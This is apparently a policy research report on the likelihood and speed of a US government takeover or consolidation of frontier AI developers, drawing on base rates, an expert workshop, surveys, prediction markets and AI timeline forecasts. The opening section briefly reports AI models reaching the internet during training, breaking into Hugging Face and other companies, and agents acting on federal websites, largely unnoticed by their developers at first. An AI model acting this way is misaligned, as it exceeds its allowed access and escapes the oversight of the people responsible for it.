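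In August 2001, Washington's response to earlier incidents gave little sign that it would take airport screening away from private companies. But years of reports on bad screening had shown Congress what was wrong, so it could act quickly after the September 11 attacks killed thousands of people. The reviews, contacts and test results of 2026 could likewise help the government act quickly after an AI catastrophe. The airport case also suggests that a takeover requires deaths on a large scale, and no known AI incident of 2026 came close to that. These are well-known cases rather than a representative sample, so they can show how a takeover might follow a series of incidents that hadn't prompted one, but not how often it would.

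### Finding out late

Officials can't react to an incident they haven't heard about, and in 2026 they often depended on the companies to tell them.

| Incident | First sign | When OpenAI understood it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Late May | 20 July | 21 July |
| Agents on federal websites | During the summer | Still reviewing on 25 September | 25 September |
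| Internet access during training | 20 September | Same day | 25 September |

An OpenAI team saw a model reach the internet in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't understand what it meant. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, but OpenAI took another four days to trace the activity to its own models. So even fully cooperative OpenAI leaders could not have told the government the whole story before 20 July. OpenAI has since improved its monitoring, and it noticed the September problem within minutes, but it still took five days to tell the public.

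Release reviews do little to fix this because they begin only when a developer plans to share a model with outsiders. The model behind most of the July break-in was for internal research only. If companies keep more of their strongest models internal, whether for safety or to speed up their own research, the government could test products and still know little about the most capable systems.

Outsiders are also less likely to notice an internal incident. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken in, although two of the companies that Claude models reached had noticed nothing. A model that learned to do most of a company's AI research might harm nobody outside the company at first. That ability could still be a stronger reason for a takeover than any of the 2026 incidents, but officials would hear of it only from the company, a whistleblower or someone they had placed inside.

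Companies have mixed reasons to tell officials about flaws in their products. Anthropic's experience in June showed that officials might shut down a product within days of hearing about a flaw, which could tempt an executive to fix the next one quietly. But OpenAI and Anthropic did tell the government about the cryptographic weaknesses. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. Officials could inspect that documentation if the law also required companies to hand it over.

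AI developers must report some incidents to governments, but not always to the White House. A California law passed in 2025 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The 15 days start when the company discovers the incident, so the law wouldn't have made OpenAI understand the signs of late May any sooner. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with European law, also covers reports to outside authorities.

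Late disclosure affects what officials decide as well as when they decide it. The two weeks of OpenAI's first pause seem to have been over by the time the company announced it on 18 August. In September, OpenAI announced its second pause within hours of disclosing the federal website incidents. Officials therefore learned of the danger and the company's remedy at almost the same time, which makes it easier to leave the company in charge. If the remedy failed, they would have less time for a takeover. The Commerce Department was able to act against Fable 5 in three days because the model was already on sale. For an internal model, the three days would start only when someone told the department that the model existed.

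## Base rates and expert estimates of a government-led AI project

A few months of incidents without a takeover are too little evidence to estimate how likely one is. Researchers have instead counted how often the US government controlled important technologies in the past and asked informed people for estimates. Both methods give a probability of around 30%, but this is for government control of AI development, which would not necessarily reduce the number of developers.

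### Counting past technologies

To estimate a base rate, a researcher chooses a group of similar past cases, defines the outcome, and decides whether it happened in each case. All three steps involve judgement, and when there are few cases, these choices can change the estimate a lot.

Bill Anderson-Samways, an AI policy researcher, compiled a list of technologies that resemble AGI in at least one of three ways: they spread through the whole economy, as the computer did; they were ambitious goals of a scientific field; or they have both civilian and military uses. One count based on his list covers 27.5 technologies from 1886 to 2023. In this count, a technology is government-controlled if the US government could make at least half of the important decisions about its development and deployment just before it first succeeded. Some technologies are counted in fractions because several actors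 developed them. The electronic computer, for example, counts as one-third government-controlled.

| Group | Technologies | Under US government control | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| World wars and Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| Peacetime | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| High cost | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Lower cost | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

"High cost" means over $1 billion today, adjusted for the size of the economy at the time. Frontier AI belongs in that group. Counting each expensive technology three times raises the overall rate from 28% to 31%. Adding the effects of war and cost together would double-count projects such as the atomic bomb, which are in both groups.

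A forecast can combine the war and peace rates. Suppose AGI has a 56% chance of arriving within ten years and otherwise arrives later. In a peaceful scenario, the next ten years are all peaceful, as are 80% of later years. In a cold war scenario, the United States and China are in a cold war for the next ten years, and 70% of later years are peaceful.

- **Peaceful scenario:** the rate for later years is 0.8 × 19% + 0.2 × 35% = 22.2%, so the overall rate is 0.56 × 19% + 0.44 × 22.2%, or about 20%.
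- **Cold war scenario:** the rate for later years is 0.7 × 19% + 0.3 × 35% = 23.8%, so the overall rate is 0.56 × 35% + 0.44 × 23.8%, or about 30%.

If AGI were certain to arrive within ten years, the two estimates would be 19% and 35%, because they would exclude later years. The current rivalry with China looks more like the second scenario.

These figures are uncertain because they rest on few cases. If one of the three expensive government projects had not been a government project, the high-cost rate would be 25%, almost the same as for cheaper technologies. Three cases out of eight are statistically compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 76%. The difference in rates between war and peace could also easily be due to chance. Even if it is real, war may not be the cause, because the comparison is mostly between the years from 1914 to 1991 and the years before and after.

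Critics also dispute some of the count's classifications. The aeroplane is listed as privately developed because the Wright brothers had no government affiliation, although companies such as Boeing and Lockheed built aircraft for the government during the Second World War. The decoding of the human genome is also listed as private, although the US government started and directed the Human Genome Project and provided much of its funding. Reclassifying both as government-controlled would raise the overall rate from 28% to 35%, as big a change as moving from the average to the wartime rate.

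The dispute is partly about which stage of a technology matters. One critic argued that if the first invention counts, AI is already a private technology, because governments had little involvement in inventing neural networks. The example is weak, since the US Navy funded the perceptron, an early neural network. But the objection is good, because a government could ignore an invention for decades and take control only when it became powerful. The defence is that nobody knows which stage will matter most for AGI, so it is reasonable to use a mixture of stages.

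The list also includes foreign inventions, such as the car. These lower the rate because they count as technologies that the US government didn't control. Counting only technologies developed in the United States would make more sense for a forecast about American AI companies.

### The IAPS workshop

Anderson-Samways later took that approach with Delaney in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. The study describes a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The experts' past employers included the Defense Department, the CIA and a national laboratory.

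The workshop used the IDEA protocol, a method for collecting expert judgements. The name stands for its four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each participant studies the question alone and gives a first estimate with reasons.
2. **Discuss.** Participants see one another's estimates and reasons, here under pseudonyms, and discuss their differences.
3. **Estimate.** Each participant gives a final estimate.
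4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the final estimates, in this case by averaging them.

The discussion is meant to help participants clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and they don't have to agree at the end (*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, 2025).

The question was about AIR-10, an AI that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving AI algorithms and designs. In principle, researchers could test for it by giving some teams one week with the system and others ten weeks without modern AI, then asking judges to compare the results without knowing which team produced them. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop developing the model and acquired the finished model for its own use.

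Participants gave an average probability of 34% that a government-led project would build AIR-10, assuming it first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. The unconditional probability is lower. For example, if AIR-10 had a 70% chance of first appearing in the United States by then, the chance of both that happening and a government-led project building it would be about 24%.

The forecasters' average was 28% and the policy experts' was 40%. Good forecasters have a better record than subject experts on questions about the next year or so, but there is much less evidence about longer periods. The experts may also know things about Washington that the forecasters don't. The groups are so small that one person can account for much of the gap. If one expert had answered 30 points lower, the experts' average would have fallen to 34%.

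Participants also gave a range they were 90% confident would contain the answer of an ideal forecaster with all obtainable information. The average range was 11% to 61%. The discussion did little to narrow it, and participants' first estimates closely predicted their final ones.

Before the discussion, the organisers showed participants 35 American technologies in five overlapping groups. The government had led 78% of very expensive projects, 63% of ambitious scientific ones, 57% of those with civilian and military uses, and 40% of those that spread through the economy, but 23% of past AI breakthroughs. Weighting the groups equally gave a 59% chance that the government would lead the development of AIR-10, with a range of 21% to 88%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, but the final average was still far below 59%. Four participants thought the government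 would prefer to support private companies, and four thought AIR-10 might arrive too soon for the government to organise a project.

The 59% and the earlier 28% come from much of the same history, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. The difference between them shows how much the estimate depends on which cases a researcher includes.

### Which projects would leave fewer developers

The workshop divided the 34% among five kinds of project. The last column applies the test used for consolidation, under which a developer is independent if neither the state nor another company decides what it trains.

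| Kind of project | Probability | Would it leave fewer independent developers? |
|---|---|---|
| The government coordinates two or more developers in a central project | 14% | Yes, if they merge or give up their own frontier training |
| One company agrees to build the system under contract | 9% | Usually not, since its rivals continue and it can keep its other work |
| A government laboratory builds it | 4% | Only if the government also closes or absorbs private developers |
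| The government moves a company's project to its own laboratory partway through | 4% | Yes, if it takes the company or its team and not just a copy of the model |
| The government legally compels a company to build it | 3% | Yes, if the order takes over the company's frontier training |

Seizure and compulsion together account for only 7 of the 34 points, about a fifth. None of the 35 past technologies involved nationalization, and three participants thought American politics ruled it out.

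The consortium matters most for consolidation. Participants thought the government would want talent from across the industry and would be reluctant to pick a winner. One pointed out that a consortium might need coordination but not a large sum from Congress. Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act offer a legal way to form one. OpenAI has also promised in its charter to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. But two participants doubted that such fierce rivals could work together well.

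*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* doesn't estimate how often a consortium would end its members' separate work. If half of them did, and every case of seizure or compulsion also removed a developer, the chance of consolidation through these projects would be 7 + 4 + 3 = 14%. Counting every consortium and every government laboratory would raise it to 25%, while counting no consortium would lower it to 7%. All three figures assume that AIR-10 appears in the United States by 2035.

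They also leave out some kinds of consolidation. The government might take over a company that had already built AIR-10. Two participants thought nationalization was more likely at that point than partway through development, because officials would have seen impressive results. The government might also merge several companies, only for another developer to build AIR-10 first. The total chance of state consolidation could therefore be higher than 14%, even if the government is unlikely to build AIR-10 first.

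### What has changed since the workshop

The workshop took place before the events of 2026, and several of its participants' assumptions now need updating.

The government probably has less time to set up a project than some experts expected. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a panel surveyed in April and May 2026 predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The typical expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR reported that Mythos had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Faster progress strengthens the argument that AIR-10 will arrive before the government can set up a project to build it.

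The government has also found easier ways to get control, such as the order that shut down Fable 5 and the later release reviews. Neither would count as a government-led project, because officials didn't decide when training started or stopped. But officials who can delay a dangerous model have less reason to build their own.

Other developments make a project or takeover more likely. Participants saw competition with China as a strong reason for the government to act, and Chinese developers have since come within a few months of the American frontier. Nationalization is also less politically taboo now that Trump has discussed public stakes in AI companies and a senator has proposed taking half their shares.

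One participant thought a sudden disaster was unlikely to cause a takeover, because the government would know about progress inside AI companies and wouldn't be surprised. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI itself took weeks to understand, weakens that argument.

Overall, these changes probably make the government less likely to build the first AIR-10, but more likely to take over a company afterwards. The 34% estimate covers only the first possibility, so a new workshop should ask about both.

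### Newer surveys

Surveys from 2026 give better evidence about the conditions for a takeover than about a takeover itself. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, run between April and July, of 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom worked or had worked for the US government. The respondents' median estimate for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. The people who might advise on a government project therefore mostly expect very capable AI within the workshop's period.

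They seem less keen to build it. When asked what kind of AI development to prioritise, only 10% chose general-purpose systems with high autonomy, roughly what AIR-10 would be. Some also complained that the government can't independently test advanced AI. Officials with these views might try to restrict a powerful system before trying to build one.

The expert panel expected AGI much later, with a median date of 2050 if it arrives this century. But the panel used a harder test, which required AGI to outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost, and most of the panel to agree that it existed. An AI could speed up AI research tenfold long before passing that test.

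In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel's next survey, the typical expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June, two days before the US government issued its order against Fable 5. The order didn't count as such a restriction because the model had already been released, but it suggests that the experts may have underestimated how soon governments would act.

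In the same survey, the typical expert gave a 62% chance that an AI accident or attack would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Together, these estimates imply about a 15% chance by 2031, or roughly 3% a year. The chance of such an event leading to a government takeover would be lower, because governments often respond to disasters of that size with new rules and leave the industry in private hands.

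Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, with 362 responses. More than 60% said that nationalizing a frontier developer would concentrate the ability to build frontier AI in fewer hands, and 53% said the same of a conflict between the United States and China. These answers don't show how likely respondents thought either event was. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* reports that three-quarters expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over governments. Most of them therefore probably didn't expect governments to take over the leading developers.

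## What forecasting platforms say about nationalization

Forecasting platforms let anyone predict whether a government will take over an AI developer and revise that prediction as news comes in. On Metaculus, people submit probabilities and the site combines them. On Manifold, they bet against one another in a play currency called mana (Ṁ). On Kalshi and Polymarket, they use real money to trade contracts that pay $1 if the event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%.

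Forecasts of nationalization range from 10% to 78%, mostly because the questions are worded differently. Most of the figures predate the events of 2026.

### What each question counts

Two of the Metaculus questions begin *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*. One ends "be part of a nationalized organization", and the other, from 2021, ends "be part of a government project". Neither names a country, so a Chinese state laboratory could presumably count. A US takeover wouldn't count if it came after the first AGI was developed, or if a different group developed it first.

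Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, which covers the period before 2030, has the most detailed definitions of nationalization. Hard nationalization means the US government gets majority ownership and voting rights, or exercises comprehensive control, for example by making all staff federal employees and choosing the executives. Soft nationalization means at least one condition is met in each of two of three categories (management, operations and finance).

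Some of the soft conditions are very mild. Compulsory cybersecurity rules stricter than the industry standard would satisfy the operations category, and compulsory profit-sharing with the government would satisfy the finance category. A company subject to both would meet the test even if officials never interfered with a training run. Compulsory approval of foreign customers is another operations condition, so Anthropic arguably met half of the test for 18 days in June 2026, when the order on Fable 5 required a licence for foreign users.

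Manifold's other questions leave more to the discretion of the person who settles them. *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* requires "direct managerial authority" that is dominant but not necessarily complete. Its author promises to use "reasonable judgement" in edge cases. The answer would be yes if the National Security Agency copied OpenAI's models, even if OpenAI could keep training new ones as before.

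Manifold's *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies* uses the same definition of control. Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* has a shorter deadline, and its definition of control includes the power to override the company's leaders on releasing models. A lenient judge might have resolved that question as yes in June 2026.

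| Question | Platform | Date | Participants | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AGI comes from a government project | Metaculus | October 2024 | 90 | 10% |
| First AGI comes from a nationalized organization | Metaculus | End of 2024 | 69 | 12% |
| US functionally controls Anthropic by the end of 2027 | Manifold | April 2026 | 4 | 14% |
| US controls Anthropic or its major technologies before 2030 | Manifold | April 2026 | 23 | 23% |
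| US controls OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030 | Manifold | November 2024 | 67 | 37% |
| Hard nationalization of any frontier company before 2030 | Manifold | September 2025 | 9 | 47% |
| Soft nationalization of any frontier company before 2030 | Manifold | September 2025 | 9 | 78% |

The market on hard and soft nationalization is the best evidence that wording matters, because one small group of traders estimated the odds of all the versions at the same time. They gave hard nationalization a 21% chance for OpenAI and a 47% chance for any frontier company, and they gave soft nationalization of any company a 78% chance. These differences within one market cover most of the spread in the table.

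Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024) put the chance of soft nationalization of at least one company at 75% in October 2025, close to Manifold's figure. But only three people had made forecasts, and they gave xAI 25%, while Manifold's traders gave it 56%. The close match on the chance for at least one company may be luck.

Manifold's definition of "any frontier company" includes developers of models with over a trillion parameters that cost more than $10 million to train, which now covers companies well behind the leaders. Traders gave this group of "other" firms a 39% chance of hard nationalization, higher than they gave any of the four companies the market names.

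Taken literally, the company prices for hard nationalization imply that the government would probably take over several companies together. The prices for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and the "other" firms add up to 21 + 25 + 19 + 30 + 39 = 134%. If the others count as one company, traders expected an average of 1.34 takeovers, but they gave only a 47% chance of any takeover. If at least one happened, the average would be 1.34 ÷ 0.47, or nearly three of the five. The market had nine traders, and it is hard to know whether any of them had thought this implication through.

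### The shareholding proposals

The real-money contracts are on whether the US government will own any shares in a company, a much smaller step than nationalization. This became a serious possibility in June 2026, when the president, a socialist senator and the head of OpenAI all supported some form of public ownership.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been discussing a government stake in the company with the administration for over a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give citizens a share of the money AI makes. On 2 June Bernie Sanders announced his 50% bill, which would fill a public fund with a one-time tax paid in stock. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American $1,000 a year, Tom's Hardware reports.

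Three days later Trump told reporters that making the public partners in AI "would be a beautiful thing". Lichtenberg cites a Cato Institute estimate that his administration already held shares, warrants or golden shares in about 20 companies.

The proposals called for very different kinds of stake. Sanders's tax would be compulsory and large enough to give the government control of the companies. Under the Trump and OpenAI version, companies would donate a small amount of stock, between 1% and 5% according to industry sources cited in Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026). This would mainly give the government a financial interest in the companies' success.

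### How OpenAI's price reached 64%

Polymarket's OpenAI contract stood at 13% in mid-May. In early June it rose from 18% to about 64% in three days, which Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence* (2026) called "a regime change in market expectations". Within two weeks the price had fallen back to about 20%.

The news had such a large effect because the contract pays out if the government acquires any equity by 31 December 2026, so Altman's donation would be enough. Once the likely donor and recipient had both spoken in favour, a trader could reasonably think that only the paperwork remained.

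But the two sides had not agreed on terms, the government might need authority from Congress, and OpenAI's existing investors, including Microsoft and Amazon, had their own rights to protect. It made sense for the price to fall as traders realized how much had to happen in under seven months.

Prices on Kalshi moved sharply too, as figures from Octagon AI (2026), which compares market prices with its own model's forecasts, show:

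| Date | OpenAI's price on Kalshi | News at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | 2% to 13% | Sanders announces his bill |
| 5 June | 19% to 55% | Trump's remarks, and reports of talks with OpenAI |
| 9 June | 40% to 26% | A report the day before that there is no deal or timetable |
| 10 June | 24% to 44% | OpenAI had filed for a stock market listing two days earlier |

Octagon AI attributes the rise on 2 June to new OpenAI products, but Sanders's bill seems a more likely cause. Octagon mainly attributes the rise on 10 June to news that was already five days old. Some of these swings may have happened only because a few people changed their orders.

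Thin trading certainly mattered on Polymarket. Polymarket's *Which companies will the US take a stake in?* showed only $1,150 of trading on the OpenAI contract by mid-May. On 14 July, Accrue's *Which companies will the US take a stake in?* listed the total as $1,000, apparently rounded to the nearest thousand, which would mean it was still below $1,500. If both figures are right, traders exchanged no more than about $350 while the price rose by some 50 points and fell back.

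A displayed price can change without a trade. In mid-June, Prediction Hunt's *Which companies will the US take a stake in before 2027?* listed Anthropic at 71% on Polymarket. That figure was the midpoint between the highest offer to buy, at 62 cents, and the lowest offer to sell, at 80 cents. On Kalshi, the figure was 26.5%.

A trader could have bought "yes" on Kalshi for 27 cents and "no" on Polymarket for 38 cents, spending 65 cents in total. One of the two bets would normally pay $1. In a busy market, traders seeking that profit would quickly close the price gap. But few contracts were for sale, and many Americans may have been unable to place the Polymarket bet, since The Information reports that Polymarket offers its bets on private companies only to customers outside the United States.

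The trader could also lose both bets, because Polymarket accepts a binding agreement to acquire shares, while Kalshi's rules require the government to acquire them. This would happen if officials signed a deal in December and received the shares in January.

### What became of the proposals

When Altman's 5% plan became public in early July, a person familiar with the talks told Axios they were still "very preliminary" (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). Anthropic and the White House hadn't discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026), yet Polymarket's price for one had been 71% in June. By 14 July, the price was 20% for Anthropic and 16% for OpenAI.

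By August, commentators were asking what OpenAI hoped to gain from a government stake. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby argued that the company's finances were weak and that a stake would signal to investors that Washington supported Altman. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might be seeking protection from regulation and Chinese competition. If they are right, a financial crisis at OpenAI could revive the proposal, probably with a much larger stake in exchange for rescue money.

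No share transfer appears to have followed by early December, and Congress hasn't passed Sanders's bill. A small stake is still possible because it needs far less agreement than a takeover.

### A hazard rate from prices

In August 2026, Kalshi's prices implied a 16% chance of government stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, 34% by the end of 2027 and 48% by the end of 2028. For both 2027 and 2028, that works out to about a 21% chance of it happening during the year if it hasn't happened before then.

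| Deadline | Price | Chance of no stake by then | Hazard rate for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 16% | 84% | |
| End of 2027 | 34% | 66% | (84 − 66) ÷ 84 = 21% |
| End of 2028 | 48% | 52% | (66 − 52) ÷ 66 = 21% |

The price rises by 18 points in 2027 and 14 in 2028, but the hazard rate, meaning the chance of a stake in a year if none has happened before, is 21% in both years. The 2028 rise is smaller because a stake is more likely to have happened already by then. If the rate stayed at 21%, the chance of a stake by the end of 2030 would be 1 − 0.52 × 0.79², or about 68%.

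The implied rate for the rest of 2026 was higher, since a 16% chance over the remaining four or five months is equivalent to 34% to 41% over a full year. Traders presumably thought that the talks already under way and OpenAI's plans to list its shares raised the chance during those months.

The same arithmetic can update an old forecast. In September 2025, Manifold's probability of hard nationalization of any frontier company was 47%, with a little over four years left until the deadline. That implies a hazard rate of about 14% a year. With no takeover by early December 2026 and an unchanged rate, the probability for the remaining three years would be about 37%. The events of 2026 might have moved it further in either direction, but the 47% figure doesn't account for the more than a year that has passed without a takeover.

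### Why a 1% stake is not control

The 21% is the hazard rate for a government shareholding, and using it for a takeover would be a serious mistake. Robinhood's *Which companies will the US take a stake in this year*, a market for the same kind of contract, counts any direct ownership of equity, including shares that a government wealth fund holds, so a single share would apparently be enough.

A 1% stake in OpenAI would be worth $8.5 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation, almost as much as the government agreed to pay for 9.9% of Intel. If the shares were ordinary ones, the stake would carry only about 1% of the votes. The other shareholders could still choose the directors, who would appoint the managers who decide what to train. In May 2026 the government signed letters of intent to take non-controlling stakes in nine quantum computing companies, without merging any of them.

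To estimate the chance of consolidation from the chance of a government stake, a forecaster also needs the probability that a stake leads to consolidation. If one stake in 20 led to state control of a developer's training within a few years, a 48% chance of a stake would add 2.4 percentage points (0.48 × 0.05) to the chance of consolidation.

Owning a stake might itself influence how the government treats developers. Axios points out that the government would have a financial interest when it decided whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. How that would affect its decisions is speculative. If it owned shares only in OpenAI, it might go easier on that company than on its competitors. If it owned 5% of every developer, it would gain little when one took customers from another, so it might be more tolerant of a merger.

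### How reliable the forecasts are

Few of these markets had enough participants to correct a bad price. By April 2026, total trading in Manifold's market on the functional seizure of Anthropic had reached only Ṁ150. Manifold gives new users Ṁ1,000 in play money, so one newcomer could have moved the price a long way. Play money can still produce good forecasts when many people compete for a reputation, but this market had only four traders.

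Some of the forecasts are hard to reconcile. In early 2025, Manifold's traders gave a 42% chance that a top American AI lab would be nationalized by 2030, and a 45% chance that the United States or Britain would nationalize a frontier lab by 2035. Both figures come from related questions listed beside Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized*. The second question adds a country and five years, but its probability is only three points higher. Metaculus forecasters rated a "government project" slightly less likely than a "nationalized organization", although the first phrase seems broader.

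Traders have less incentive to correct a mispriced contract when its deadline is far away. If a real-money contract with four years left is priced at 10% but should be at 2%, a trader can buy "no" for 90 cents and will almost certainly collect $1. The gain is about 2.7% a year, which a savings account might beat, so an unlikely takeover can stay overpriced for years. Forecasters face an even longer wait on Metaculus's government-project question about the first AGI, which is scheduled to settle in 2099.

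A market's probability can also move because a subject gets attention, without any change in what governments are doing. The probability on Manifold's question about control of OpenAI rose by 15 points when Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*. Traders may have learned something from his argument, but some were probably just thinking about the subject for the first time.

The outcome of a bet also depends on how the person settling it reads the criteria. Manifold's question about the first nationalized lab depends partly on whether leading news networks use the word "nationalized". Journalists often use it for minority shareholdings, so a donated 5% stake could in principle settle the question as yes. The criteria for soft nationalization name OpenAI in a sentence that should cover every company on the list, so whoever settles the bets on the other companies will have to decide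 what the author meant.

The 10% and 12% on Metaculus deserve the most weight because they combine many people's judgements, but they are about two years old and cover only the first AGI. They are well below the workshop average of 34% in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, partly because that figure includes private contractors and consortia. Manifold's 47% deserves much less weight, even though its definition of hard nationalization is clearer. The Kalshi contracts help track the shareholding proposals but provide almost no information about who will direct AI development.

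### A question that would measure consolidation

None of the platforms' questions measures how many independent developers remain. The Metaculus question on a government project comes fairly close, but it could resolve yes if a state laboratory built the first AGI while every private company kept operating. Manifold's question about the first nationalized lab has the same limitation, because a new state project that became the country's leading lab would also count.

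A better question would be: "Before 1 January 2030, will US government action cause at least one of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to lose control over which frontier models it trains?" A company would count as having lost control once a government body or another developer had made those decisions for 90 days in a row. This threshold would exclude a brief seizure like Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which lasted 55 days.

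The rules would have to separate state action from ordinary business. The sale of one developer to another would count only if officials had ordered, financed or openly arranged it. A company that simply fell behind its competitors wouldn't count. A joint project under the Defense Production Act would count if its members gave up their own frontier training.

Forecasters should also give separate probabilities that fewer than five developers, fewer than three, or only one will remain. Seizing one struggling company and creating a single national project would both reduce the number, but the national project would take far more time, money and cooperation. A companion question could replace the 2030 deadline with the day AI passes a stated capability test, because a merger in 2029 might already be too late.

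## Whether a government could finish before transformative capability

No government has taken over a frontier developer, so the best evidence on how long it would take comes from older cases and the narrower orders of 2026. The table lists them from fastest to slowest. Where a government combined separate companies, the takeover lag ends when those companies began to work as one system.

| Case | Decision lag | Takeover lag | Trigger to control |
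|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 order, 2026 | 3 days | Hours | 3 days |
| Steel mills, 1952 | 4 days | Hours, then lost in court | 4 days |
| Car industry, 1941–42 | 6 weeks | 2½ weeks | 2 months |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | 8 weeks | Same day, without a merger | 2 months |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | 4 months | 1 week | 4 months |
| Executive Order 14409, 2026 | 9 weeks at most | 2 months | 4 months |
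| Blacklisting of Anthropic, 2026 | 7 weeks | Up to 6 months | 7½ months |
| RCA merger, 1919 | A few weeks | 7½ months | 8 months |
| Railways, 1917–18 | Almost 9 months | 6 weeks | 10 months |
| NASA, 1957–58 | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Airport screening, 2001–02 | 10 weeks | 12 months | 14 months |
| Radio stations, 1917–18 | Same day | 15 months | 15 months |
| Manhattan Project, 1939–42 | 27 months | 7 months | 34 months |

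In the quickest cases, the government stopped something, paid for something, or left each company running much as before. Getting separate operations to work as one took 8 to 15 months for RCA, the railways, airport screening and the radio stations. These times exclude the output lag, which ranged from 7 months for the covid vaccines to almost 11 years for the Moon landing.

A merger of AI developers within six months of a trigger would be faster than any of those four combinations. It would probably need willing companies and an agreement drafted in advance. A year is closer to the historical norm. Two years is plausible if the companies resist, since the forced sale of TikTok took 21 months.

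### When AI might get there

Several forecasters brought their AI timelines forward in November 2026, after METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now expects AI that can replace a leading company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). A week later, *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presented a variant of the project's model that gives later dates. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions, including that of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. The table also includes two surveys from earlier in the year.

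| Forecast | What AI has to be able to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Replace all of a company's AI researchers and be worth more to it than the world's best researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Beat top experts at virtually every task, enough to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| ronbodkin, November | Beat top experts at virtually every task | February 2029 |
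| Patel, November | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| National security practitioners, April to July | Have human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field | Median 2032 |
| Expert panel, April to May | Outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical job, at a reasonable cost | Median 2050, if this century |

Automating all white-collar work is the closest of these tests to transformative capability. AI that replaced AI researchers would probably come a little earlier and might by itself change the balance of power if one country had it first.

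The gap between 2027 and 2029 comes mostly from different assumptions about how fast AI's research judgement improves. In the AI Futures model, it improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin's version keeps that rate for choosing small experiments whose results hold up at larger scale, because developers can check those results and train on them. It uses only half a standard deviation a year for judging whether a better test score means a more useful model, which is much harder to check. Setting both rates to three moves the date from February 2029 to June 2027. Nobody has measured the slower rate well enough to settle the matter, and the 20-month difference is longer than most of the takeovers in the first table.

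A government might have more time if it only needed to act before AI visibly changed the economy. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI very soon but expect AI to take a very long time to transform the physical world. If they are right, factories and laboratories will still look familiar several years after AI can do all the intellectual work in them. A government that took over the developers during those years would still be acting after AI had reached transformative capability.

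### Is progress speeding up?

METR's study of Anthropic persuaded many forecasters because METR had access to the company's internal information. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing data on computing, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup.

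The size of the speed-up is very uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the speed-up fell to 1.4 times with other companies' models included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main conclusion.

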